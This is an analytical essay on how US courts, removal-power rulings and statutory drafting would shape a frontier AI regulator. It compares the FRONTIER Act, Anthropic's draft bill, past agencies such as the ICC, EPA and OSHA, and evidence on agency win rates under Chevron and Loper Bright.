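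The Court made an exception for the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, it voted five to four against letting the president remove Lisa Cook, a Fed governor, while her lawsuit continued. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, the majority reasoned that the Fed follows the tradition of the First and Second Banks of the United States, which early Congresses shielded from presidential control.

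Sotomayor asked why monetary policy alone should be exempt from the rule. It is a good question because the Federal Reserve also writes and enforces rules for private banks. But the Federal Reserve's exception is unlikely to help an AI regulator, which would have no eighteenth-century predecessor.

In a separate opinion, Justice Gorsuch worried that the ruling leaves agencies' vast powers intact and moves them to the president. According to Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026), he urged the Court to make more use of other limits, including the nondelegation and major questions doctrines and the rule against vague laws. The phrase "acceptable levels" of risk would be an attractive target for challenges based on those limits, though no other justice joined his opinion.

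### What independence is still possible

The regulator proposed in the FRONTIER Act would not be independent. It would sit in a department that also promotes American business, and combining regulation with promotion caused the Atomic Energy Commission a lot of trouble. The Secretary's own interests could also become an issue. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with the family of the current Secretary, Howard Lutnick, influenced his decisions on chip exports.

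The Congressional Research Service lists several ways Congress can still limit a president's influence over a commission, including Senate confirmation, quorum requirements and supermajority votes. For example, if a commission had three members from the president's party and two from the other, Congress could require four votes to make a rule. But the minority could then block necessary rules, and a president who can dismiss any member could leave the minority seats empty. Requiring four votes would be especially risky for emergency orders.

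The bill also requires the Secretary to explain each final order in writing, publish it with redactions and send it to Congress within three days. These procedures would make a bad decision harder to hide or defend, though they would not stop a president from directing one.

Congress could also separate finding facts from giving orders. Roberts distinguished the power to sue from powers "of an investigative and informative nature", which may only assist Congress. Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump’s dismissal powers* quotes him as accepting that Congress may set up independent agencies to help with its own functions. Congress could probably create a laboratory to test frontier models and report back, with directors the president could not dismiss. The laboratory could warn the public, but an official under the president would have to order a halt.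 Access might also be a problem, because forcing developers to hand over their models resembles executive power.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the legislative branch's only role would be an annual report by the Government Accountability Office on whether the market for verifiers is competitive and independent. The verifiers themselves might offer some independence, but they would need licences from an official appointed by the Secretary.

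### The June 2026 suspension

The federal government has already halted frontier models without a dedicated AI regulator. In June 2026 it forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. It used export controls, which Congress designed to keep sensitive goods and technology from foreign rivals, not to decide whether a product is safe for Americans.

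Export controls suit a government that wants to act quickly, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most decisions made under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, including that act's usual right to judicial review. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, would give a developer a hearing within weeks, a written explanation and a route to court.

The suspension therefore weakens the argument that a statute would give the government a dangerous new power, because officials could already stop a model, with fewer safeguards for the company. It also raises concerns about political misuse. The Trump administration had banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February, so outsiders could reasonably ask whether the company's models were more dangerous than its rivals'. A public standard and published reasons would make that question easier to answer.

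The bill would make its emergency procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The developer could sue to stop any other attempt. But the clause applies only when the government acts because of such a risk, so an official could cite espionage or a foreign army's use of the model instead. A judge would then have to decide whether that was the real reason, and judges are usually reluctant to second-guess the executive on national security.

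### Anthropic's draft

Anthropic confirmed on 16 October that it was circulating its own draft bill. The bill would let the government block a model's release or use if there was an imminent risk of harm on the same scale as in the FRONTIER Act, but only with a judge's approval. Developers would have to test their most powerful models, publish the findings, accept independent evaluation and maintain strong security.

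The draft would give the final decision to a federal judge, whom the president cannot dismiss because federal judges have life tenure. After June, Anthropic has an obvious reason to want this safeguard, which would also protect its competitors from a government that wanted to favour Anthropic.

The main objection to making a regulator seek a court order is that a model already spreading across the internet may do damage before lawyers can finish their filings. But federal judges can issue temporary restraining orders within hours, sometimes without hearing the other side. Congress took the same approach in the Toxic Substances Control Act, which requires the EPA to ask a court to deal with an imminently hazardous chemical, although the agency can sometimes make a proposed rule take effect immediately.

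Judges' limited expertise is a harder problem. Under the FRONTIER Act, a judge would review whether the Secretary's assessment was reasonable. Under Anthropic's draft, the judge would probably have to decide whether the risk was real before any harm occurred, using evidence that few people outside the leading laboratories can evaluate. A cautious judge might refuse an order because the government had not proved its case, even though waiting for proof would be reckless.

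Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. The draft would override some state laws, including California's. Anthropic had written in June that states should keep their full authority unless Congress passed a strong federal law, so its position is consistent only if the draft is strong enough.

### A commission, voluntary standards or self-regulation

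*The AI Regulatory Commission* (Sunstein, 2026) proposes a new agency, probably with five members. Cass Sunstein is a legal scholar who ran the White House's regulatory review office under President Obama. The commission could investigate companies, require regular reports, make rules, impose civil penalties and issue emergency orders. Sunstein is undecided on whether it should license developers or charge them for its costs.

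Sunstein would prefer the commission to be independent but doubts that Congress can still make it so. He suggests that the president publicly promise to dismiss members only for good cause. No court could enforce the promise, and a president who wanted to break it would probably do so in the cases where it mattered. The promise might still make it politically harder to dismiss a member. Five members would also bring more perspectives than one Secretary but would decide more slowly.

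Sunstein would generally require the commission to consider costs and benefits, "specified and spelled out in a sentence or two". The EPA's experience suggests that drafters would need to word that requirement very carefully, especially if it made the commission prove that benefits exceed costs. Sunstein calls his notes preliminary and tentative, and they are best read as a list of choices for drafters.

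Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, a senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, has supported a lighter approach. The Future of AI Innovation Act, which she introduced with three colleagues in 2024, would have given the government's AI Safety Institute a statutory basis and had it develop voluntary standards. Developers have little reason to sue over a standard they can ignore, and a technical institute can build expertise before anyone asks it to enforce rules. But the Act would not have let the institute make an unwilling company fix or withdraw a model, which is a much more serious weakness after the incidents of 2026 than it seemed in 2024.

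A self-regulatory body would go further by letting the industry write and enforce binding rules under a public agency's supervision. The US already regulates stockbrokers this way. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation, can fine or expel its members, while the Securities and Exchange Commission approves its rules and hears appeals. An AI version could pay higher salaries than a government office and change its rules faster.

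Critics object that the largest developers would write rules to suit themselves or to burden smaller rivals. A supervising agency could reject such rules, but only if it had enough experts to recognise them, which removes part of the advantage of having a private body write them. The Constitution also bars Congress from giving private bodies unsupervised government power. In 2024 the D.C. Circuit temporarily stopped FINRA from expelling a firm before the Securities and Exchange Commission had reviewed the decision. A private AI body that ordered an immediate halt could face the same objection. The FRONTIER Act's verifiers are less exposed to it because they only report and recommend.

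President Trump prefers a looser approach and has encouraged "self-policing", according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). In September he and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord that includes internal and external auditors. The accord is voluntary, so a company could leave it without breaking the law.

### After the November elections

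Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a full House vote in December, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). But by early December Congress had not passed it or any rival bill. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any bill that has not become law by then lapses, and its supporters would have to introduce it again.

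The Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Lau and colleagues write that Trahan is revising the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to her changes. Her version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. It would also widen incident reporting and add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors with little human involvement.

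The change on state laws would make the federal act a minimum standard, which could avoid the argument over the word "new". But a court would then have to decide whether a state law with stricter deadlines and narrower duties is weaker or stronger than the federal act. The change could also lose Republican votes, since a single national standard was one of the bill's main attractions for Obernolte's party.

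AP found no consensus in Congress on the main contents of a bill, whether to override state laws, or whether the Senate needs a new AI committee. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human intelligence. A new House caucus on AI safety has Democratic and Republican co-chairs and more than two dozen members.

Most Senate bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so the Democrats would need at least four Republicans. If President Trump vetoed the bill, they would need two-thirds of both chambers, which means about 31 more votes in the House and 11 in the Senate if everyone voted. A regulator he opposes is therefore unlikely before 2029, unless a serious incident changes many Republican minds. One he accepts might come sooner, but he would want to control it, and after *Slaughter* Congress has few ways to prevent that.

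## What the cases share and where they differ

The table compares the eight cases. The "first major ruling" is the first ruling on how far the regulator's powers went, so disputes over a single decision, such as Diane Blood's, do not count. The last column gives the time from that ruling to the statute that changed the disputed wording.

| Regulator | Main ambiguity | Ranking of goals | Style of review | First major ruling | Result | Time to repair |
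|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interstate Commerce Commission | No stated power to set rates; vague exception for unequal rates | None | Courts heard new evidence and decided afresh until 1910 | Maximum Rate case, 1897 | Lost | 9 years for rate-setting, 13 for the exception |
| US nuclear regulators | Vague standard ("adequate protection") | Safety first, up to a level the regulator sets | Deferential on reactor safety, strict on environmental procedure | Fermi reactor, 1961 | Won | None needed |
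| EPA (toxic chemicals) | Vague standard ("unreasonable risk") | None; risk weighed against cost | Substantial evidence | Asbestos ban, 1991 | Lost | 25 years |
| HFEA | Outdated definition of an embryo; broad licensing power | None, but some absolute bans | Purposive on law, deferential on science | Cloned embryos, 2001–03 | Lost, then won on appeal | Under 3 weeks for a ban on reproductive cloning, 7 years for the full revision |
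| Ofcom | Broad duties, with the detail in codes | More protection for children than adults; otherwise none | Deferential on technical rules | Wikipedia case, 2025 | Ministers won | None so far |
| EU AI Office | Vague duties; gaps in its power to order changes | None | Independent on law, deferential on complex science | None yet | – | – |
| State AI bodies | Developers define key terms; no express power to halt a model | Mainly one goal, preventing catastrophes | Varies by state | None yet | – | – |
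| FRONTIER Act (bill) | "Imminent" risk; unclear power to require fixes | Benefits against risk for verifiers; silent on emergency orders | Reasonableness review of emergency orders | Not enacted | – | – |

Courts have tested only the first five statutes. The type of ambiguity does not explain the results, because all five contained at least one vague phrase and three of the regulators won.

Who brought the challenge fits the outcomes much better. Both losing regulators faced companies that stood to lose money from the disputed order, while the winners faced labour unions, an anti-abortion party and a charity. The losing regulators also faced the strictest review, under laws that let companies carry on unless the regulator proved its case, whereas nobody could run a reactor or create an embryo without a licence. These differences occur together, so five cases cannot show which matters most.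 Studies of many agencies can help assess some of them.

### How often agencies win

Kent Barnett and Christopher Walker (2017), in *Chevron in the Circuit Courts*, examined 1,558 agency interpretations that federal appeals courts reviewed between 2003 and 2013. The courts upheld 71% of them. Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, reports that agencies won 77.3% of the time when judges applied *Chevron*, 56.0% when they applied the less deferential *Skidmore* test, and 38.5% when they decided the question without deferring to the agency.

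These gaps probably exaggerate the effect of deference, because judges chose which test to apply. They tended to use *Chevron* for formal rules that an agency had carefully drafted and opened to public comment, and such rules might have been upheld more often under any test.

*Loper in Practice in the Lower Courts* (2026), by James Goodwin and Federico Holm, covers 91 rulings from the 14 months after *Loper Bright*. Goodwin and Holm wrote it for the Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group that favours regulation. They counted a ruling as a win for the agency whenever the court accepted the agency's reading of the statute, even if the rule was later struck down for another reason.

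| How the court resolved the question | Cases | Agency wins |
|---|---|---|
| An earlier *Chevron* ruling still applied | 5 | 5 |
| The statute was unambiguous | 19 | 4 |
| Congress had given the agency discretion | 18 | 16 |
| The judge chose the best reading | 49 | 27 |
| All | 91 | 52 |

Agencies won 57% of the cases. Goodwin and Holm compare this with win rates above 70% under *Chevron*. Barnett and Walker's overall figure of 71% is a fairer comparison because it covers every test that judges used, and it implies a fall of about 14 points. But with only 91 cases, chance could move the win rate by ten points either way. The sample is also small compared with the more than 400 citations of *Loper Bright* that Craig (2025) counted in the ruling's first six months, in *The Impact of Loper Bright v. Raimondo*. A Justice Department lawyer has described agencies' win rates since the ruling as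 "pretty consistent", according to Thomson Reuters' *Loper Bright Has Not Yet Led to an Anti-Reg Tsunami*.

The contrast between 16 wins in 18 cases and 4 in 19 suggests that drafters should grant discretion in plain words, but judges partly assign these categories after making up their minds. They can find a grant of discretion when they agree with the agency and call the statute clear when they disagree. The same pattern existed under *Chevron*, when agencies won 93.8% of the cases that reached the second step but 38.8% of those that judges settled at the first, according to the Federalist Society's *Chevron Deference in the Circuit Courts*.

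*Deference Realities* (Stiglitz, 2026) covers a much longer period. Stiglitz used language models, checked against experts' readings, to analyse about 500,000 published rulings by federal appeals courts and the Supreme Court since 1875. In the appeals courts, agencies won about 60% of the time before 1938, a period when judges mostly decided the law for themselves. They won about as often between 1938 and 1983, when judges deferred occasionally, and again under *Chevron*. After adjusting for changes in the judges and agencies involved, Stiglitz still found no consistent link between deference and how often agencies won.

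Agencies may have adapted their readings of statutes to how closely they expected courts to review them. Walker reports in Law & Liberty's *Do Judicial Deference Doctrines Actually Matter?* that some of the 128 rule-drafting officials he had earlier surveyed thought their agency interpreted statutes more aggressively when it expected *Chevron* deference. If an agency wins six of ten cases with cautious readings under strict review, and six of ten with bold readings under deference, then deference has increased its power without changing its win rate.

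Stiglitz thinks adaptation would hide only part of any effect, and he puts more weight on judges' limited time. Judges cannot re-examine most cases from scratch, so they tend to accept the agency's view whatever the doctrine. In the few cases they care about, they can reach the result they want under any doctrine. An order halting a frontier model would almost certainly be one of those few, so an average of 57% or 60% poorly predicts how it would fare.

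### Does court review slow agencies down?

Many American legal scholars argue that courts, presidents and Congress have made rulemaking so burdensome that agencies avoid it, a problem they call ossification. *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (Yackee and Yackee, 2012) tests this claim on 2,792 rules that the Interior Department proposed between 1950 and 1990. It compares the years before 1976 with the years after, when the supposed burdens were in place.

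The department proposed over 50% more rules a year in the later period, and it finished almost the same share of them (89% before, 88% after). But it became slower, completing about 80% of its rules within 200 days of proposing them in the earlier period and only about 40% in the later one. It still finished most rules within a year, and only 17 in the whole study took five years or more. Some of the extra time went into better explanations. The average proposal from the National Park Service, part of the department, grew from 1,161 words to 3,206.

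Pierce (2012), in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, replied that nothing in the study undermines the ossification thesis. He also appealed to the many specialists who see ossification as a serious problem (GW Regulatory Studies Center, *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*). That is weak evidence, since specialists are more likely to notice the rules that stall. But the study does have a serious gap because it could not count rules that officials never proposed, as Yackee and Yackee acknowledge. In addition, the Interior Department deals with matters such as hunting, grazing and national parks, so few of its rules resemble a limit on a dangerous technology sold by rich companies.

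Workplace safety is a closer comparison. GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012) covers 58 major standards that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued between 1981 and 2010. They took an average of 93 months, 39 of them between the proposal and the final rule. Officials and outside experts blamed new procedures, changing priorities and the substantial-evidence test, which also applies to the EPA's chemical rules. These explanations come from interviews, and a GAO director told a congressional hearing that the GAO could not always tell why OSHA took so long, according to EHS Today's *GAO Chief*.

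Congress or a court had set a timetable for nine of the 58 standards. Those nine took about 55 months on average, compared with about 100 for the rest. The timetables may not explain the whole difference, because Congress probably intervened where support was strongest, and it exempted at least three of the standards from some of the usual procedures.

According to Jotwell, William Jordan's *Ossification Revisited* examined what happened after courts sent rules back to agencies in 71 cases. It concludes that judicial review interferes with rulemaking less than critics claim but may discourage agencies from writing complex rules. Most rules about frontier models would be complex.

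### From rules to recalls

The best-known account of courts changing an agency's behaviour is *The Struggle for Auto Safety* (1990) by Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst. In 1966 Congress gave a new federal agency, later named the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the job of making carmakers design safer vehicles. Mashaw and Harfst found that the agency began with ambitious rules but from the mid-1970s relied increasingly on recalls.

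Mashaw and Harfst attribute much of the change to defeats in court. In 1972 an appeals court agreed that the agency could require technology carmakers had not yet perfected, but it sent back the rule on automatic restraints because the agency had not specified the crash-test dummy precisely enough. In 1978 another court struck down important parts of a rule on truck brakes after the new systems proved unreliable on the road. Recalls were easier to defend because the agency only had to show that a particular vehicle had a defect, a question judges knew from ordinary product-liability cases. They doubt that recalls did much for safety.

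Yackee and Yackee think scholars have relied too heavily on case studies, and they cite the book as an example. Politics could also explain why the agency turned from rules to recalls. In 1974, after complaints from drivers, Congress stopped the agency from requiring devices that kept a car from starting until people fastened their seat belts. The same law required manufacturers to repair safety defects free of charge. Officials could have responded to that law by turning to recalls even if they had never lost a case. Mashaw and Harfst accept that politics mattered, and they describe the courts as part of a wider legal culture that was hostile to the agency's rules.

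Courts sometimes pushed the agency toward regulation. After the 1983 *State Farm* ruling, the government had to reconsider its decision to drop the automatic restraint requirement, and it adopted a new rule the following year.

A move from rules to recalls would do more damage in frontier AI than with cars. A garage can fix a faulty car, but a developer cannot recall copies of a model that people have already downloaded. Recalls also tend to follow accidents, which is too late if the first accident could be a catastrophe. The EU's AI Act could encourage such a move, since its text lets the Commission order a recall more easily than it can require a developer to reduce a risk.

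### Agencies with several goals

Eric Biber, in *Too Many Things to Do* (2009), argues that an agency with conflicting goals will neglect those that are hard to measure. He draws on economic theory about employees with several tasks, and his examples are mainly agencies that manage federal land. Foresters could measure the timber they sold much more easily than the wildlife habitat they protected. Biber did not test the theory statistically, but it fits the Atomic Energy Commission, which could count new reactors but not the accidents it had prevented. An AI regulator could likewise count product launches and investment, but not the harms it had prevented.

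Christopher Carrigan's *Structured to Fail?* (2017) offers broader evidence from the grades that the White House budget office gave about a thousand federal programmes under President George W. Bush. Regulators with other duties scored lower on average than agencies that only regulated or did not regulate at all. However, the grades reflect the budget office's own idea of good performance, and Congress may give the hardest jobs to regulators with other duties.

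Carrigan also studied the Minerals Management Service, which collected oil revenue and regulated offshore drilling until the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010. He argues that the agency's conflicting duties explain less of the disaster than critics claimed, because politicians had wanted more domestic oil for years and any agency would have felt that pressure. The 1974 split of the Atomic Energy Commission supports this view, since the new safety regulator still had some of its predecessor's habits when the Three Mile Island accident happened. Separating safety from promotion is probably worthwhile, but it does not remove the political demand for growth.

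### What the evidence misses

Famous failures are overrepresented in this literature and in the eight cases. The early Interstate Commerce Commission and the first asbestos ban are well known largely because they went badly. Fewer books would be written about a regulator that made sensible rules and met little resistance.

Companies also choose which cases to fight. In private disputes the two sides usually settle the obvious cases, so judges see mostly close ones. Stiglitz argues that this selection matters less for major federal rules, because suing is cheap compared with complying. When the EPA had to cover a challenger's legal fees, it paid roughly $100,000 each time. Even if a lawsuit cost $1 million, a company with a 1% chance of overturning a rule would gain on average by suing if the rule cost it more than $100 million.

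Figures on court outcomes leave out the rules an agency never attempts. The main effect of the asbestos ruling was that the EPA stopped restricting existing chemicals, and the agency's later court record does not show this.

### What carries over to frontier AI

Leading AI developers are rich enough to sue over almost any costly order, much as the railroads were. But there were hundreds of railroads, whereas the EU sent its safety questions to only about ten AI companies. A regulator could therefore hear every developer's objections before it acted, and one lawsuit could settle a rule for the whole industry, but the regulator could lose most of its authority in a single case. Officials who depend on a few companies for information may also hesitate to antagonise them.

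The pace of AI development makes the older cases look less useful as guides, because a railroad rate or a chemical limit was still relevant after five years in court and a frontier model probably would not be. If the statute itself were defective, the regulator could not count on a quick repair. Apart from the emergency ban on reproductive cloning, the repairs in the table took between seven and 25 years.

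Much of the evidence about a dangerous model would also be secret. A test showing that a model can help build a biological weapon could be useful to a terrorist, and the developer would want to protect its trade secrets. American courts expect an agency to show the public its important evidence before making a rule, as the EPA learned in the asbestos case. An AI statute could let judges and security-cleared lawyers see the full record. But outside scientists still could not check it, and the Atomic Energy Commission's handling of the failed cooling tests shows that officials may also use secrecy to hide their own mistakes.

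The main difficulty is that the harm might come before the judgment. A court can wait for better evidence in an ordinary dispute, but waiting is risky if that evidence would only come from the catastrophe itself.

### Express powers

Of the drafting choices, stating a power explicitly in the statute has the best support. The Interstate Commerce Commission could not set future rates until Congress explicitly gave it that power in 1906, and the EPA obtained far more test data once it could order tests directly. A general power to make rules may not be enough. One lawyer quoted by Thomson Reuters says such a power will not by itself lead courts to defer to an agency, and Hickman and Wildermuth likewise want judges to look first at the words that grant the power.

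An AI statute should therefore say whether the regulator can demand access to a model, require changes to it, delay its release or order its withdrawal. The main difficulty is political, as New York's legislature found when it dropped its ban on dangerous releases. A vaguer law might have passed more easily, but the regulator would then have had to persuade the courts that it had powers the legislature had avoided deciding on.

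A list of powers can also become a limit, as it did for President Trump in the tariff case. Drafters can add a general clause covering other measures against the same risk, though judges often read such clauses narrowly in light of the listed powers. The regulator would still be better off with a list than without one.

### Ranked goals

When a statute puts safety first, a company cannot overturn a safety measure merely by showing that it is expensive. For this reason, regulators have generally found the American laws on nuclear safety and air quality easier to defend than the balancing test for chemicals.

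Ranking goals has less effect inside the agency, as the Atomic Energy Commission's research budget showed. Legislators who want a ranking to affect budgets could fund safety testing separately and let an outside body publish the results.

An absolute priority can also produce bad decisions. A model that creates a small risk might speed up the discovery of medicines that save many lives, and the regulator could not take that benefit into account. One answer is to copy the nuclear law's two tiers, but the legislature should define the minimum level of safety as clearly as it can, because companies would dispute it.

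### Adjustable technical definitions

Any fixed definition of a frontier model will eventually be wrong. The British embryo law had to be read broadly after only eleven years, and AI changes much faster. A regulator that can update the definition does not have to wait for the legislature, but this power helps only if the regulator can use it in practice. In 1989 OSHA tried to update exposure limits for hundreds of air contaminants in one rule. An appeals court struck down the rule in 1992 because OSHA had not shown that each substance posed a significant risk and that each new limit would reduce that risk as far as feasible.

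Another part of air-pollution law avoids this problem. Congress named the pollutants itself, so the EPA can set technology standards for their sources without first proving that each pollutant is harmful. It must review those standards at least every eight years. An AI statute could name dangerous capabilities, such as expert help with biological weapons, and leave the regulator to decide how to test for them. The regulator would have to review its standards far more often, perhaps every six months.

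The tests must also be precise enough for a developer to know whether its model will pass. A court rejected the crash-test dummy because it lacked this precision, and a language model is harder to standardise than a dummy because a small change in a question can change the model's answer.

The objection to adjustable definitions is that they let a regulator expand its own remit. The FRONTIER Act prevents this by allowing thresholds to rise but not fall. A better compromise would let the regulator lower a threshold, within limits the legislature sets, after finding that models below that threshold have one of the named capabilities. Each change might still bring a lawsuit, and frequent changes would make it harder for developers to plan.

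### Time-limited orders

A temporary order lets a regulator act before it has proved its whole case, but OSHA's experience shows how easily this power can become useless. OSHA issued nine emergency standards between 1971 and 1983, and courts suspended or struck down five of them in whole or in part. The last lowered the limit on asbestos exposure. OSHA estimated that six months under the new limit would prevent at least 80 eventual deaths, but the court found the projections too uncertain to show a "grave danger". OSHA issued no more emergency standards until the pandemic. In January 2022 the Supreme Court blocked its order requiring large employers to have their workers vaccinated or tested.

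The statute made matters worse by requiring OSHA to replace each emergency standard with a permanent one within six months, although the agency took almost eight years on average to issue an ordinary standard.

A sister agency that regulates mines has used a similar power much more successfully. According to the GAO, it issued five emergency standards between 1987 and 2012, and nobody challenged them in court. It regulates one industry, inspects every mine at least twice a year, and faces a less demanding standard of review. A frontier AI regulator would also have a narrow remit, and it could resemble the mine agency more closely if it tested models regularly instead of waiting for a warning.

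The FRONTIER Act avoids OSHA's deadline problem because the Secretary can renew an order every 90 days without writing a permanent rule, but this means a temporary order could last for years. Requiring stronger evidence at each renewal would help, though a regulator that had prevented a disaster might have no new evidence.

### Fast review in one court

Sending every case to one court would stop companies from choosing the judges most likely to favour them, as chemical companies can under the toxic substances law. It would also let that court build expertise and set up secure facilities for secret evidence. A deadline for judgment matters just as much, because the first cases under the EU's Digital Services Act took so long.

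Congress tried a specialised court for railroad cases in 1910. The Commerce Court soon gained a reputation for siding with the railroads against the Interstate Commerce Commission. In January 1913 the Senate removed one of the court's judges, Robert Archbald, for improper business dealings with companies that included railroads, and Congress abolished the court later that year. If all challenges went instead to an existing court with a varied caseload, such as the D.C. Circuit, that court would be less vulnerable to capture by one industry. But a mistaken ruling there would bind the regulator nationwide, and no other appeals court could disagree with it.

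Fast review also gives judges less time to understand the evidence. If Stiglitz is right that overworked judges tend to defer, a short deadline could weaken their check on the regulator unless the court had its own technical advisers.

### The case for strict review

All five choices could make a regulator stronger, and a power to halt a leading company's main product is easy to abuse. In *A New Age Dawns on First Street*, Mulvey and Pepson (2026) defend strict review on constitutional grounds. Mulvey was lead counsel for fishing companies in the *Loper Bright* litigation, so he has an interest in the question. Mulvey and Pepson object that *Chevron* treated gaps in a statute as grants of power, although a legislature's silence may mean nothing. They also see no good reason for judges to defer to the government's reading when they would not defer to either side's in a dispute between two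 private companies.

The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, which employs Mulvey and Pepson, welcomes the fall in agencies' win rates that Goodwin and Holm found. Its *De Novo Review Is Working* (2026) treats the fall as a sign that courts are correcting agencies that exceeded their authority. Win rates cannot show whether this is right, because they would fall whether judges were blocking more unlawful rules or more lawful ones.

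*Regulatory Settlement, Stare Decisis, and Loper Bright* (Bressman and Stack, 2025) followed two decades of regulations that the D.C. Circuit had upheld under *Chevron* and found that agencies seldom reversed their interpretations. That generally weakens another argument for strict review, which is that deference lets agencies keep changing their positions. But the EPA's changes of method on methylene chloride show that politically contested rules can still change from one administration to the next.

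The argument is stronger for frontier AI than for most regulation. After *Slaughter*, a federal regulator would probably answer to the president. Because there are so few developers, an order against one could also give another a large advantage. The suspension of Anthropic's models in June 2026 showed how quickly the government can act when it faces little review.

OSHA's asbestos order shows the harm that can result when courts require too much certainty, and nobody will have better data on an AI catastrophe than OSHA had on asbestos. Judges could reasonably be strict about whether the statute allows an order and whether the regulator has treated similar companies alike, but more lenient about the regulator's forecast of the danger. This would still leave some room for abuse, since an official who wanted to punish a company would probably present the order as a technical forecast.
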